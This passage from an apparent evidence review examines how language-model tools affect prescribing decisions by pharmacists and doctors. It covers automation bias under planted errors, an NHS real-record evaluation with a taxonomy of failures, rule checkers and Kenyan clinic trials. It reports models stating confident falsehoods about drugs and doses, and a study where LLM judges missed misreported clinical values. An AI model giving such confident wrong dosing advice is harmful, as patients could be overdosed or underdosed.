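| Correct judgements (of 213) | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |
| Mean time per prescription | 2.33 min | not applicable | 1.12 min |

The pharmacists improved on the model by dismissing ten of its 15 false alarms, though they also dismissed one genuine alert. They may have done slightly better than the table shows. When the experts looked again at prescriptions they had passed but others had flagged, they judged three inappropriate after all. The pharmacists had objected to all three in both rounds. The experts knew by then who had flagged what, so their second review is weaker evidence than their first.

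Most of the errors were fairly easy to check against a text. In 51 of the 67 cases, the drug didn't fit the recorded diagnosis. The pharmacists caught 31 of these without the model and 50 with it. They also caught all 11 wrong doses with the model, up from five without it, and all five duplicated treatments, up from one. Some of this gain may come from having the package insert on screen, since the pharmacists otherwise looked things up by hand. A third round with the inserts but no model would have separated the effect of the inserts from that of the model.

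The inserts also made the model more reliable. Without them, it made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions (19.7%), including 19 pieces of wrong dosing advice and 16 nonexistent drug interactions. With them, it made false statements about ten (4.7%), eight of which concerned interactions. None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study could not test whether the model would detect one.

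When the pharmacists worked with the model, their review time halved, and they objected to none of the 136 appropriate prescriptions it had passed. They may have been right to agree so readily or, more worryingly, they may barely have read them. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the model missed none of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists had no missed errors to find. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check prescriptions without an alert too lightly, and recommend regular audits of those prescriptions. Including a few errors that the model has missed would test this directly.

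### Reviewing complex hospital cases

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested pharmacists on 40 fictional cases across 16 specialties, with a median of 13 medication orders each. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors, which the researchers created using a hospital's records of past mistakes. Six pharmacists from two hospitals in Singapore each reviewed seven or eight cases without help and seven or eight different ones with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached. Reviewers got credit only if they identified the problem and proposed a suitable remedy.

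The pharmacists found 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it. The paper presents this as a gain of about a third and concludes that the combination is superior, but the differences between pharmacists alone, model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases per round, which gives only about 45 case reviews in each condition. The result is promising, but a 15-point difference could be due to chance in a study this small.

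The paper also gives two F1 values for the combination, 0.59 in the abstract and 0.49 in the results section. The reported precision of 0.57 and recall of 0.61 imply 0.59.

The effect depended on the type of error. Pharmacists working with the model caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, while the model alone caught 52%. According to the abstract, the pharmacists were 1.5 times as accurate on these errors with the model as without it. For wrong doses, they did worse with the model (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues point out that the model was trained on broad data, not just on curated drug information and the latest dosing guidelines. The pharmacists could consult the hospital's guidelines, so if bad advice explains the worse result, they must sometimes have trusted the model over their own sources.

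In the outpatient study by Liu and colleagues, dose checking improved with the model, but the task was simpler than in the hospital cases. The model compared each dose with the range in the package insert and had no information about the patient's kidney function. In the hospital cases, 16 of the 40 patients had moderate to severe kidney disease, so a dose within the normal range could still be wrong. A tool that does the simpler check well could easily give clinicians false confidence about the harder one.

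Looking up documents didn't help as reliably here either. Ong and colleagues connected five models to hospital drug monographs and protocols. Four improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 51% to 49%. This may be partly because their system searched for passages similar in meaning to the question, whereas the outpatient system fetched the exact entry for each drug. The models and cases also differed.

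### Choosing treatment

Pharmacists in both studies checked someone else's decision. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided for themselves what to do next for patients in five written cases, receiving new information as each case went on. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them GPT-4 in addition to the usual references.

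The doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 out of 100 and those without it 35.7, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, so the doctors added nothing measurable to the model's own answers, though this comparison is rough because it rests on only 25 answers from the model.

The scoring gave credit for correct points and didn't penalise wrong ones, so a doctor who ordered the right drug and a dangerous one would lose nothing for the second. It also favoured long answers, and adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points. The researchers rated potential harm separately and judged that 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it could have caused severe harm. The tool therefore seems to have made the plans more complete but not noticeably safer.

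Exact doses are harder to study because there is often no agreed right answer. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Seeing an AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors without it prescribed. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed shifted it by 70 ml, which wasn't statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show whether the new doses were better.

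For insulin, researchers can use an expert panel's dose as the reference. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients with and without a model's suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few clinicians, the study was likely to detect only a large improvement.

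### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is easiest to see in diagnosis, where researchers can score an answer as right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

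The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning (out of 100, after adjustment), and their top diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often. These averages cover all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations did no harm, the reasoning score was about 28 points lower on the three flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

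Every doctor in this trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Other evidence suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. The review also notes that people defer more to advice that is hard to check.

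Doctors resisted planted errors much better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read its charts, and prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for six patients with sepsis. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, including a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and leaking heart valves.

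The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so some of the protection came from general suspicion of the tool. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. The researchers had told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A dose that is wrong by 30% would be harder to spot, and probably more common.

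In this experiment, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade each doctor to accept one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians notice a bad tool by watching how their patients do. The experiment used a fictional drug and 60 fictional patients. An "AI" had labelled the patients as highly or barely sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

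In the first experiment, a drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, both for patients labelled highly sensitive and for the others. The 105 doctors gave it to 89% of the first group but only 56% of the second, and rated it more effective for the first group (69.5 against 51 out of 100, when 50 was correct for both). In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

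Part of the explanation is that the doctors left only six or seven of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they saw few recoveries without the drug. That can't explain the rating of 47.2 for the other group of patients, where they left about 19 untreated. The experiments had no group without AI labels, and deferring to a classification is more reasonable for a made-up disease than for a familiar one. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the result to real practice. Still, a clinic shouldn't count on its doctors to learn from experience that a tool's advice is poor.

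### Do experience and training help?

The clearest evidence on experience comes from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category suggested by a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
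|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience roughly doubled the chance of reading a mammogram correctly despite bad advice, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with 20 residents, also found that senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias, though its researchers want this confirmed in larger groups.

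Nagendran and colleagues found no meaningful link between doctors' years of practice and how closely their sepsis doses followed the AI's suggestions. In the simulated ward, senior doctors stopped slightly more unsafe recommendations than juniors (83% against 79%), but the difference wasn't significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% of the time against 28%). A junior doctor who can ask a colleague may therefore be about as safe as a senior one, but on night shifts there may be nobody to ask.

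The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't remove automation bias. It can't show whether the training reduced the bias, because every participant was trained.

### Showing how certain the tool is

A tool can display its confidence so that clinicians know when to check more carefully. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simple visual task in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Pharmacists compared a photo of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photo and accepted or rejected the bottle.

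Thirty US pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without. A random half saw only the AI's verdict on whether the imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probability the AI assigned to each candidate drug. The researchers chose images so that the AI was right only 79% of the time, compared with 98.5% normally. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

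| What the AI advised | No AI | Plain verdict | Verdict with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a wrong drug | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a right drug | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Accept a wrong drug | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject a right drug | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's certainty protects pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong drug, but they have very little evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles where the AI gave such advice, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions, and the percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions against 23. The benefit of showing certainty when the AI wrongly rejected a right drug is better supported, since it comes from 240 decisions per group. Even in those cases, pharmacists with either kind of AI help did worse than pharmacists with none.

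Overall accuracy was highest with the plain verdict, at 94.2%, compared with 93.1% with the certainty chart and 91.3% without AI. The plain verdict did better than the chart because pharmacists who saw the chart rejected correctly filled bottles more often. Lester and colleagues cite an average of about 1,215 prescriptions a week for a community pharmacy. At the experiment's rates, such a pharmacy would do around 70 needless rechecks a week with the chart and ten without it. The real numbers would probably be lower, because nearly a quarter of the bottles in the experiment were wrong, which would make pharmacists more suspicious. Lester and colleagues think the rechecks are worth it, and they are probably right for drugs where a mix-up could kill.

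Pharmacists who saw the chart were also 0.25 to 2 seconds faster per bottle than those who saw only the verdict.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a simpler signal. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

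The light's colour came from the average rating of three other language models. This works well for planted errors, which another model can often detect. It may work less well for a model's own mistakes, because models trained on similar text may share them, and the light would then be green when the clinician most needs a warning. The trial also tested both signals together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

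### Before or after the clinician decides

Most tools show their suggestion before the clinician decides. This is fast, and it lets pharmacists like those in the outpatient study go straight to the suspicious prescriptions. Clinicians can instead record their own decision before they see the tool's. Festor and colleagues used this order, and the doctors in their study changed the dose in 46% of cases after seeing the suggestion. The doctors most swayed by unsafe advice also tended to ask for senior help.

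Writing down a dose first gives the clinician something to compare with the tool's suggestion, which may be one reason so many of these doctors noticed the unsafe doses. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's dose first, so it can't confirm this. Deciding first can also make clinicians less likely to accept correct advice. Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists trusted the AI less and agreed with it less when they saw its output after making their own decision, whether or not it was correct.

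They also cite an experiment that showed people either a recommendation with an explanation before they decided, the same recommendation and explanation afterwards, or only the explanation beforehand. All three improved decisions, but people learned something only when they saw the explanation alone. A prescribing tool that worked this way might show that the patient's kidney function has fallen and let the doctor work out the dose.

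Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion takes clinicians longer, so it makes most sense for high-risk drugs and unusual doses. If they had to do it for every repeat prescription, they would probably type in anything to get to the suggestion.

### One answer or several

An AI system can give clinicians a ranked list of candidate treatments to choose from, instead of a single finished prescription to accept or reject. The list should make it easier to see that alternatives exist, and it fits the earlier argument for favouring recall because clinicians can ignore the extra candidates. But if the right treatment isn't on the list, they may choose the best of several bad options.

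None of the trials here directly compares a finished prescription with a ranked list. The closest is the pill experiment, which included a chart of several candidate drugs with their probabilities. Pharmacists who saw the chart followed the AI less often in three of the four situations in the table. The chart added both alternatives and a measure of certainty, so the experiment can't show which one caused the difference.

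### With or without reasons

Experiments mostly don't support the idea that giving reasons for AI suggestions helps clinicians spot bad ones by their bad arguments. In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, adding a list of the patient features that had most influenced the AI didn't change doctors' doses more than the suggestion alone did. How useful the doctors thought the explanations were was also unrelated to whether the explanations influenced them.

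The AI's screen in the simulated ward had four kinds of explanation. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the screen more when the recommendation was unsafe (960 fixations against 700), but they didn't look any more at the explanations, and they didn't look back significantly more at the charts and monitors to work out what was wrong.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested how a language model's reasoning affects doctors' diagnoses. Doctors made a diagnosis alone, then after seeing the model's diagnosis, and then after seeing its reasoning. When the model's diagnosis was biased, seeing the reasoning did not lessen the bias's effect on the doctors' answers. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so its reasoning may make the mistake more convincing.

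References may be more useful to clinicians than a list of influential features, because a pharmacist can verify a maximum dose in a package insert but can't verify the list. In the outpatient study, every alert came with the package insert text it was based on, and the pharmacists dismissed two-thirds of the false alarms. This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody tested the alerts without the text.

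### From mock tasks to the clinic

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in practice. In Lester and colleagues' experiment, 24% of the bottles were wrong, while they cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in real pharmacies. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and about 80% of the model's alerts were right. They calculate that if only 5% were inappropriate, about 35% of alerts would be right, and a pharmacist would dismiss about two alerts for each correct one.

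It is also harder to stay alert to a tool's mistakes when they are rare. A doctor who sees three bad recommendations out of six has more reason to become suspicious than one who sees three in a thousand. The planted-error trials may therefore underestimate how often clinicians would accept a given mistake in daily use, although better tools will also make fewer mistakes. Several models in these experiments, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the best available.

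Participants also had a complete written case, no other patients waiting and, in the simulated ward, no time limit. A real prescriber has to find out what the patient is taking before any tool can check it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies have used written cases, and it tests a tool that offers suggestions while the doctor is still talking to a simulated patient. A simulated consultation still leaves out the fear of harming someone, which could make clinicians either more careful or more inclined to rely on a second opinion.

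The pharmacy tasks probably carry over best to practice, because checking a prescription or a bottle of pills already means looking at a screen or a label. Written treatment cases are less like the work they represent. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial with real patients, access to a language model made no detectable difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

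## Tests on real patient records and the errors they expose

Researchers can also run a tool on the unedited records of patients whose treatment is over, then ask experts to judge what it found, missed and proposed. Nobody acts on the output, so a dangerous recommendation harms no one. But the researchers never learn what would have happened if someone had followed the advice.

Real records are messier than the written cases in most of the experiments above. They may list a drug the patient stopped taking months ago, or omit the insulin that a hospital clinic supplies. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, cite a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data.

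### Medication reviews in English general practice

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, on records covering 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. For each patient, the system read the coded history in date order, listed any medication problems and proposed an action. It had no consultation notes or drug reference and couldn't ask questions.

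Serious prescribing errors are rare, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The team instead chose 300 patients in three groups of 100. Patients in the first group had prescriptions that broke at least one of ten safety rules, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a peptic ulcer. The second group resembled the first in age, sex, number of drugs and contact with their GP (family doctor), but their prescriptions broke none of the rules. The third group came from the general population of patients whose prescriptions broke no rule, and included 50 whom the system had flagged and 50 whom it had not. The team excluded 23 patients, mostly for poor data, which left 277.

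The records couldn't show which patients had a problem. Within three months of a GP medication review, 30.8% of drugs changed if the review's codes indicated a problem and 30.2% if they indicated none. An experienced clinician therefore read all 277 records and marked the system's findings and proposals.

The clinician decided that 206 patients needed a change. The system had flagged all 206, along with 12 of the 71 who didn't need one. It identified exactly the right problems in 121 of the 206, and for 71 of those 121 it also proposed the right action. The paper reports that 46.9% of the system's answers were fully correct, but this includes the 59 patients whom the system rightly left alone. Among patients who needed a change, only 34% of its answers were fully correct.

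The perfect detection rate is also doubtful, because the clinician saw the system's answer while judging each record. When the team reran the system, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before and 37.1% of those it had not. Either most of the new flags were false alarms, or the clinician had overlooked real problems when the system reported none. Normand and colleagues calculate that a rerun would agree with the clinician on 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw. They treat the gap as a minimum estimate of how much seeing the system's answers influenced the clinician.

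The general-population results raise the same suspicion. The system flagged 46.3% of these patients, and the clinician agreed with 46 of the 51 flags reviewed. If these results are right, about two in five adults in the region need a change to their medicines. A practice with 10,000 adult patients would receive about 4,600 flags, far more than it could review quickly.

### How the system failed

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

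- **Acting too soon (51).** A 32-year-old woman had a pregnancy on record from five months earlier and was still getting the contraceptive pill. The system recommended stopping the pill at once, without checking whether she was still pregnant.
- **Applying a guideline without allowing for the patient (49).** A frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months before. The system recommended restarting all four, though the clinician thought that stopping them was appropriate near the end of life.
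- **Misunderstanding how British care works (30).** A woman took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet. The system called this a duplicate, but no single tablet provides her dose of 3.75 mg.
- **Getting facts wrong (25).** Monomil XL is a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. The system described it as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one patient's review, as a calcium channel blocker in another's and as an opioid in a third's.
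- **Taking an unsafe route to the right goal (23).** For a severely obese woman on the contraceptive pill, the system recommended stopping it first and discussing alternatives afterwards.

Failures of context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. Normand and colleagues conclude that giving such systems more medical knowledge won't fix most of their mistakes. This is plausible, but the set-up probably inflated the ratio. The instructions demanded a specific action and ruled out vague advice and referrals without a stated plan, which the team acknowledges encourages acting too soon. The system also had no notes on what the patient wanted from treatment.

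Missing instructions don't explain all the errors, though. The model was told in its prompt that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose and that very frail patients may not need preventive drugs, but it still made mistakes on both points.

Some of the marking is also debatable. The clinician marked the system wrong for recommending a statin to a 58-year-old woman with ischaemic heart disease, because her ten-year risk score was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold for treatment. But that score estimates the risk of a first heart attack or stroke. British guidance recommends statins for people who already have heart disease, so the system was probably right. There was no second reviewer to check the marking.

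The clinician also judged what would happen if someone carried out the faulty recommendations without checking them. About 48% would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could cause severe harm because it would abruptly stop verapamil in a woman who probably took it to control her heart rate. Normand and colleagues caution that reviewing long-term medicines may present fewer opportunities for serious harm than emergency prescribing.

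### Harder patients, repeated runs and other models

The system did worse with complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions, but these factors rise together, and the study couldn't separate their effects. Drug count, age and number of conditions together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so a short drug list is weak evidence that the system did well for a particular patient.

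The system's answers also varied from run to run. Across ten runs on each record, only 14% of patients got consistently similar scores. A clinician who sees one answer cannot tell whether another run would have given a quite different one. Adding a line that gave the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black made no difference to the average scores.

Normand and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b with other models, using an automatic score. gpt-oss-120b got 0.459, while MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, got 0.239. However, the reference answers were gpt-oss-120b's summaries of the clinician's comments on its output. A model that found a different but real problem would have lost marks, so the comparison favours gpt-oss-120b. Stronger models have since appeared and would probably do better on these records.

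### Prescription errors from textbooks

The benchmark in *Human-Level and Beyond* tests a similar skill on much tidier material. Its team, which included hospital pharmacists in China, built 2,259 questions from pharmacists' training textbooks. The questions cover 14 types of error, including wrong doses, duplicated treatment and unsuitable fluids for diluting injections. The team tested 18 models and had 27 pharmacists answer a sample of 100 questions closed-book.

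| Type of question | Questions in sample | Best model | Pharmacists, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 51 | 94.1% correct | 83.3% to 90.2% |
| Several right answers | 10 | 80.0% fully correct | 20.0% to 23.3% |
| Written review of a prescription | 39 | 0.431 out of 1 | 0.245 to 0.322 |

The models' largest lead is based on ten questions. The pharmacists also had to work from memory, which they wouldn't do in a dispensary, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

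The written reviews come closest to a pharmacist's job, because the reader has to name the error and suggest a remedy without a list of options. Both models and pharmacists did badly on them, partly because of the marking. An answer with the wrong error category scored zero even if its remedy was right, and the categories overlap. For example, a dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys could count as an "inappropriate dosing regimen" or an "unsuitable patient population". Training a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, on other textbook cases raised its score by nearly 30%, but some of that gain may come from learning which label the textbooks use.

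People who write test questions include the fact that makes the prescription wrong, but the records in the English study often lacked the facts that mattered. Test questions also vary in difficulty. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* reports that five models did well at spotting wrong dosage forms and routes of administration in questions from a Chinese pharmacist competition, but missed many errors in complex prescriptions in areas such as children's medicine and cancer care.

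### An early test in the emergency department

*Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested two older models on real notes from an American emergency department. The models were given the history and examination from the first doctor's note and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have a scan or X-ray, or get antibiotics. The researchers compared the models' answers with what the department did in 1,000 visits, and with the answers of a resident physician (a doctor in specialist training).

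GPT-4-turbo tended to recommend admission and imaging too often. With the simplest prompt, it recommended admission for 805 of the 1,000 patients, while the department admitted 238. The best prompt raised its accuracy to 58%, compared with 83% for the resident. It recommended imaging for 750 patients, while 630 had it. Telling it to recommend imaging only if "absolutely required" reduced the number to 631, but its accuracy stayed at 74% because it still chose many of the wrong patients.

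GPT-3.5-turbo overprescribed antibiotics. With the simplest prompt, it recommended them for 804 patients, though only 172 received them. GPT-4-turbo recommended them for between 160 and 223 patients, depending on the prompt, and reached an accuracy of 83%, compared with 78% for the resident. A program that never recommended antibiotics would also have scored 83%, because 828 patients didn't get any. With the prompt that produced the fewest recommendations, GPT-4-turbo identified only 82 of the 172 patients who received them.

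Both models are long out of date. The department's decisions were also an imperfect standard, since some of the 172 patients may not have needed antibiotics.

### What rule checkers can and can't do

A rule checker is an ordinary program that compares coded facts with a list. If a patient has a peptic ulcer and a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller, it always raises an alert.

Normand and colleagues used such rules to choose patients, which also let them test the rules. In the 52 patients whose rule breach the clinician confirmed, their system always flagged something, but in nine it missed the breach itself. The rules had caught all nine, so adding the rules to a language model would prevent some of its omissions.

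The rules also raised alerts that the clinician considered unnecessary. The clinician agreed with the rule for 51 of 73 patients (52 elsewhere in the paper). They agreed for all 15 patients who had an ulcer and took an anti-inflammatory drug, or had heart failure and took one of two unsuitable heart drugs, but for only five in ten patients flagged for missing liver tests while taking methotrexate. The clinician found a different problem in 20 of the 22 patients whose alerts seemed unwarranted, so many of them still needed attention.

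Rules also have to be programmed correctly. Each one needed dozens of codes for drugs and diagnoses, and the team discarded two of its ten rules because it had programmed them wrongly. At any given moment, the remaining eight applied to only about one adult in 700, while the language model flagged nearly half the population. The rules cover a small set of known dangers and can't be used to assess anything else.

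The herbal rule checker in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety* found no forbidden pairs in what the models prescribed for ordinary patients. Other prompts were written to provoke breaches. Some asked for a forbidden combination directly, some set up a situation that invited one, and others let the model write freely. The models broke the rules in 3.8% to 43.2% of these tests, depending on the model and its stage of training. GPT-5, without special training, did so in 28.5%.

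The clean result on ordinary patients may therefore show only that those cases rarely prompted the models to make errors. The provoked failures are easier to prevent, because a checker that reads the finished prescription correctly will block a listed pair however the request was worded.

### Which errors get caught

The table gives examples of each kind of error and the safeguard most likely to stop it. The examples come from Normand and colleagues unless the table names another source. No study has tested all these safeguards on the same errors, so the last column is a judgement based on the information available to each safeguard.

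| Error | Example | Most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patient fact | Recommended stopping simvastatin during an antibiotic course, though a note had already told the patient to stop it | A pharmacist or prescriber who reads the note |
| Wrong dose | Proposed at most half the recommended daily dose of an antibiotic for a toddler on kidney replacement therapy (Hambrick and colleagues) | A pharmacist; a rule checker only if it has doses for such patients |
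| Contraindication | Aspirin for a patient with an active peptic ulcer (the illustration given in *Human-Level and Beyond*) | A rule checker, if the ulcer is coded |
| Interaction | Warned of muscle damage from low-dose atorvastatin with amlodipine, where the risk is not significant | A pharmacist; a crude rule checker may raise the same false alarm |
| Duplicate | Recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a 6 mg tablet that doesn't exist | A pharmacist, at the latest when dispensing |
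| Omission | Didn't suggest folic acid for a patient taking methotrexate | A rule checker |
| Omission | Didn't suggest tests to explain a patient's persistently low sodium | The prescriber, or no one until follow-up |
| Invented fact | Described the painkiller Zapain as containing tramadol | A pharmacist or a drug database |
| Guideline applied without context | Recommended calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old with dementia in palliative care | The prescriber; a rule checker might agree with the tool |
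| Unneeded treatment | Recommended a blood pressure drug for a man with normal readings at home | The prescriber, or no one until follow-up |

These safeguards can miss errors they are able to catch, and clinicians often accept wrong advice. Unnecessary treatment is probably the easiest error to overlook, because the drug may be safe, the dose normal and the diagnosis plausible.

Wrong doses are harder to catch when a chatbot sounds certain. Hambrick and colleagues asked six chatbots about antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure, and the answers matched the research literature 63% of the time on average. The chatbots acknowledged uncertainty in only 37% of their answers. For one of the patients, a toddler, Claude used several correct equations but recommended too low a dose. It also stated the daily dose per kilogram as an hourly dose, which would be far too high.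 The correct equations could easily persuade a busy reader that the dose was right.

### A missing blood test

Suppose an 82-year-old man who weighs 75 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The anticoagulant apixaban would lower his risk. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but doctors halve it for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of at least 133 micromoles per litre. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. His was 150 last week, so he meets two of the criteria and should get 2.5 mg twice a day.

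The laboratory result never reached the record that the AI tool reads. The tool finds one criterion, the patient's age, and drafts an order for 5 mg twice a day. It adds that the record shows no kidney disease, although the patient has it.

The reviewer sees only the prescription and the man's age, weight and diagnosis. Apixaban is a suitable drug, 5 mg is a standard dose and he appears to meet only one criterion for a lower dose, so the reviewer approves it. The reviewer has made no mistake, given what is on the screen. The man takes twice the dose he should, and perhaps nobody notices until he bleeds or has another blood test.

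A rule checker passes the order if its programmer set missing creatinine values to count as normal, but holds it and prompts for a test if they count as unknown. A pharmacist with access to the laboratory system could also find the result.

A system can also make mistakes when it has the test result. The one in the English study made the opposite mistake with a 68-year-old man whose creatinine was 135, recommending a lower dose of apixaban although high creatinine was the only criterion for a lower dose that he met.

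The tool's own explanation may not help the reviewer much. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted clinical errors in records of AI agents' work and asked language models to find them. When the models saw only the final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct cases. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance and made them worse at spotting misreported clinical values. Human reviewers may do better, but they also need to see the patient's actual values.

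It also matters whether the tool may decline to answer. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians reviewed model answers to cases with missing information and to prompts that forced the model to commit. They judged eight answers unsafe, of which seven came from the forced prompts and none from prompts about whether the evidence was sufficient. The numbers are very small, but they fit the failures in the English study, where the instructions also demanded a definite action.

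For the man with atrial fibrillation, the tool could list the facts the dose depends on, with their dates, and show "creatinine: no result found" beside the draft. It could also propose no dose until someone supplies the result.

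## Use with patients: clinic trials, refill programmes and reported harm

Unlike the tests above, studies in which patients take the medicines can measure whether the patients get better, but researchers have rarely measured this so far. The best evidence comes from clinics in Kenya, where a language model checked clinicians' decisions. Utah is testing a refill programme that goes further, in which doctors are meant to stop approving each prescription.

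### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Penda Health runs busy clinics in Nairobi that offer primary and urgent care around the clock. Clinical officers see patients there on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. The company's tool, AI Consult, works inside the electronic record. When the clinician reaches a decision point, such as entering a diagnosis or treatment, a language model reads the notes and comments on possible mistakes.

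*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the care and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Several of the researchers work for Penda. The tool also seems to improve note-taking, which can make care look better to reviewers who judge it from the notes.

Researchers later tested a newer version of the tool in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that they assigned 52 clinical officers to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. Randomising clinicians rather than patients makes sense here, because a clinician who had learned from the tool's comments would carry that learning over to patients seen without it.

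The main outcome, treatment failure, occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference well within chance. But clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial included more than 9,600 patients and describes the tool as safe.

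The trial was large, but treatment failure was too rare for it to detect a modest benefit. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the tool to 0.8 points more. The interval should probably be somewhat wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to get similar care.

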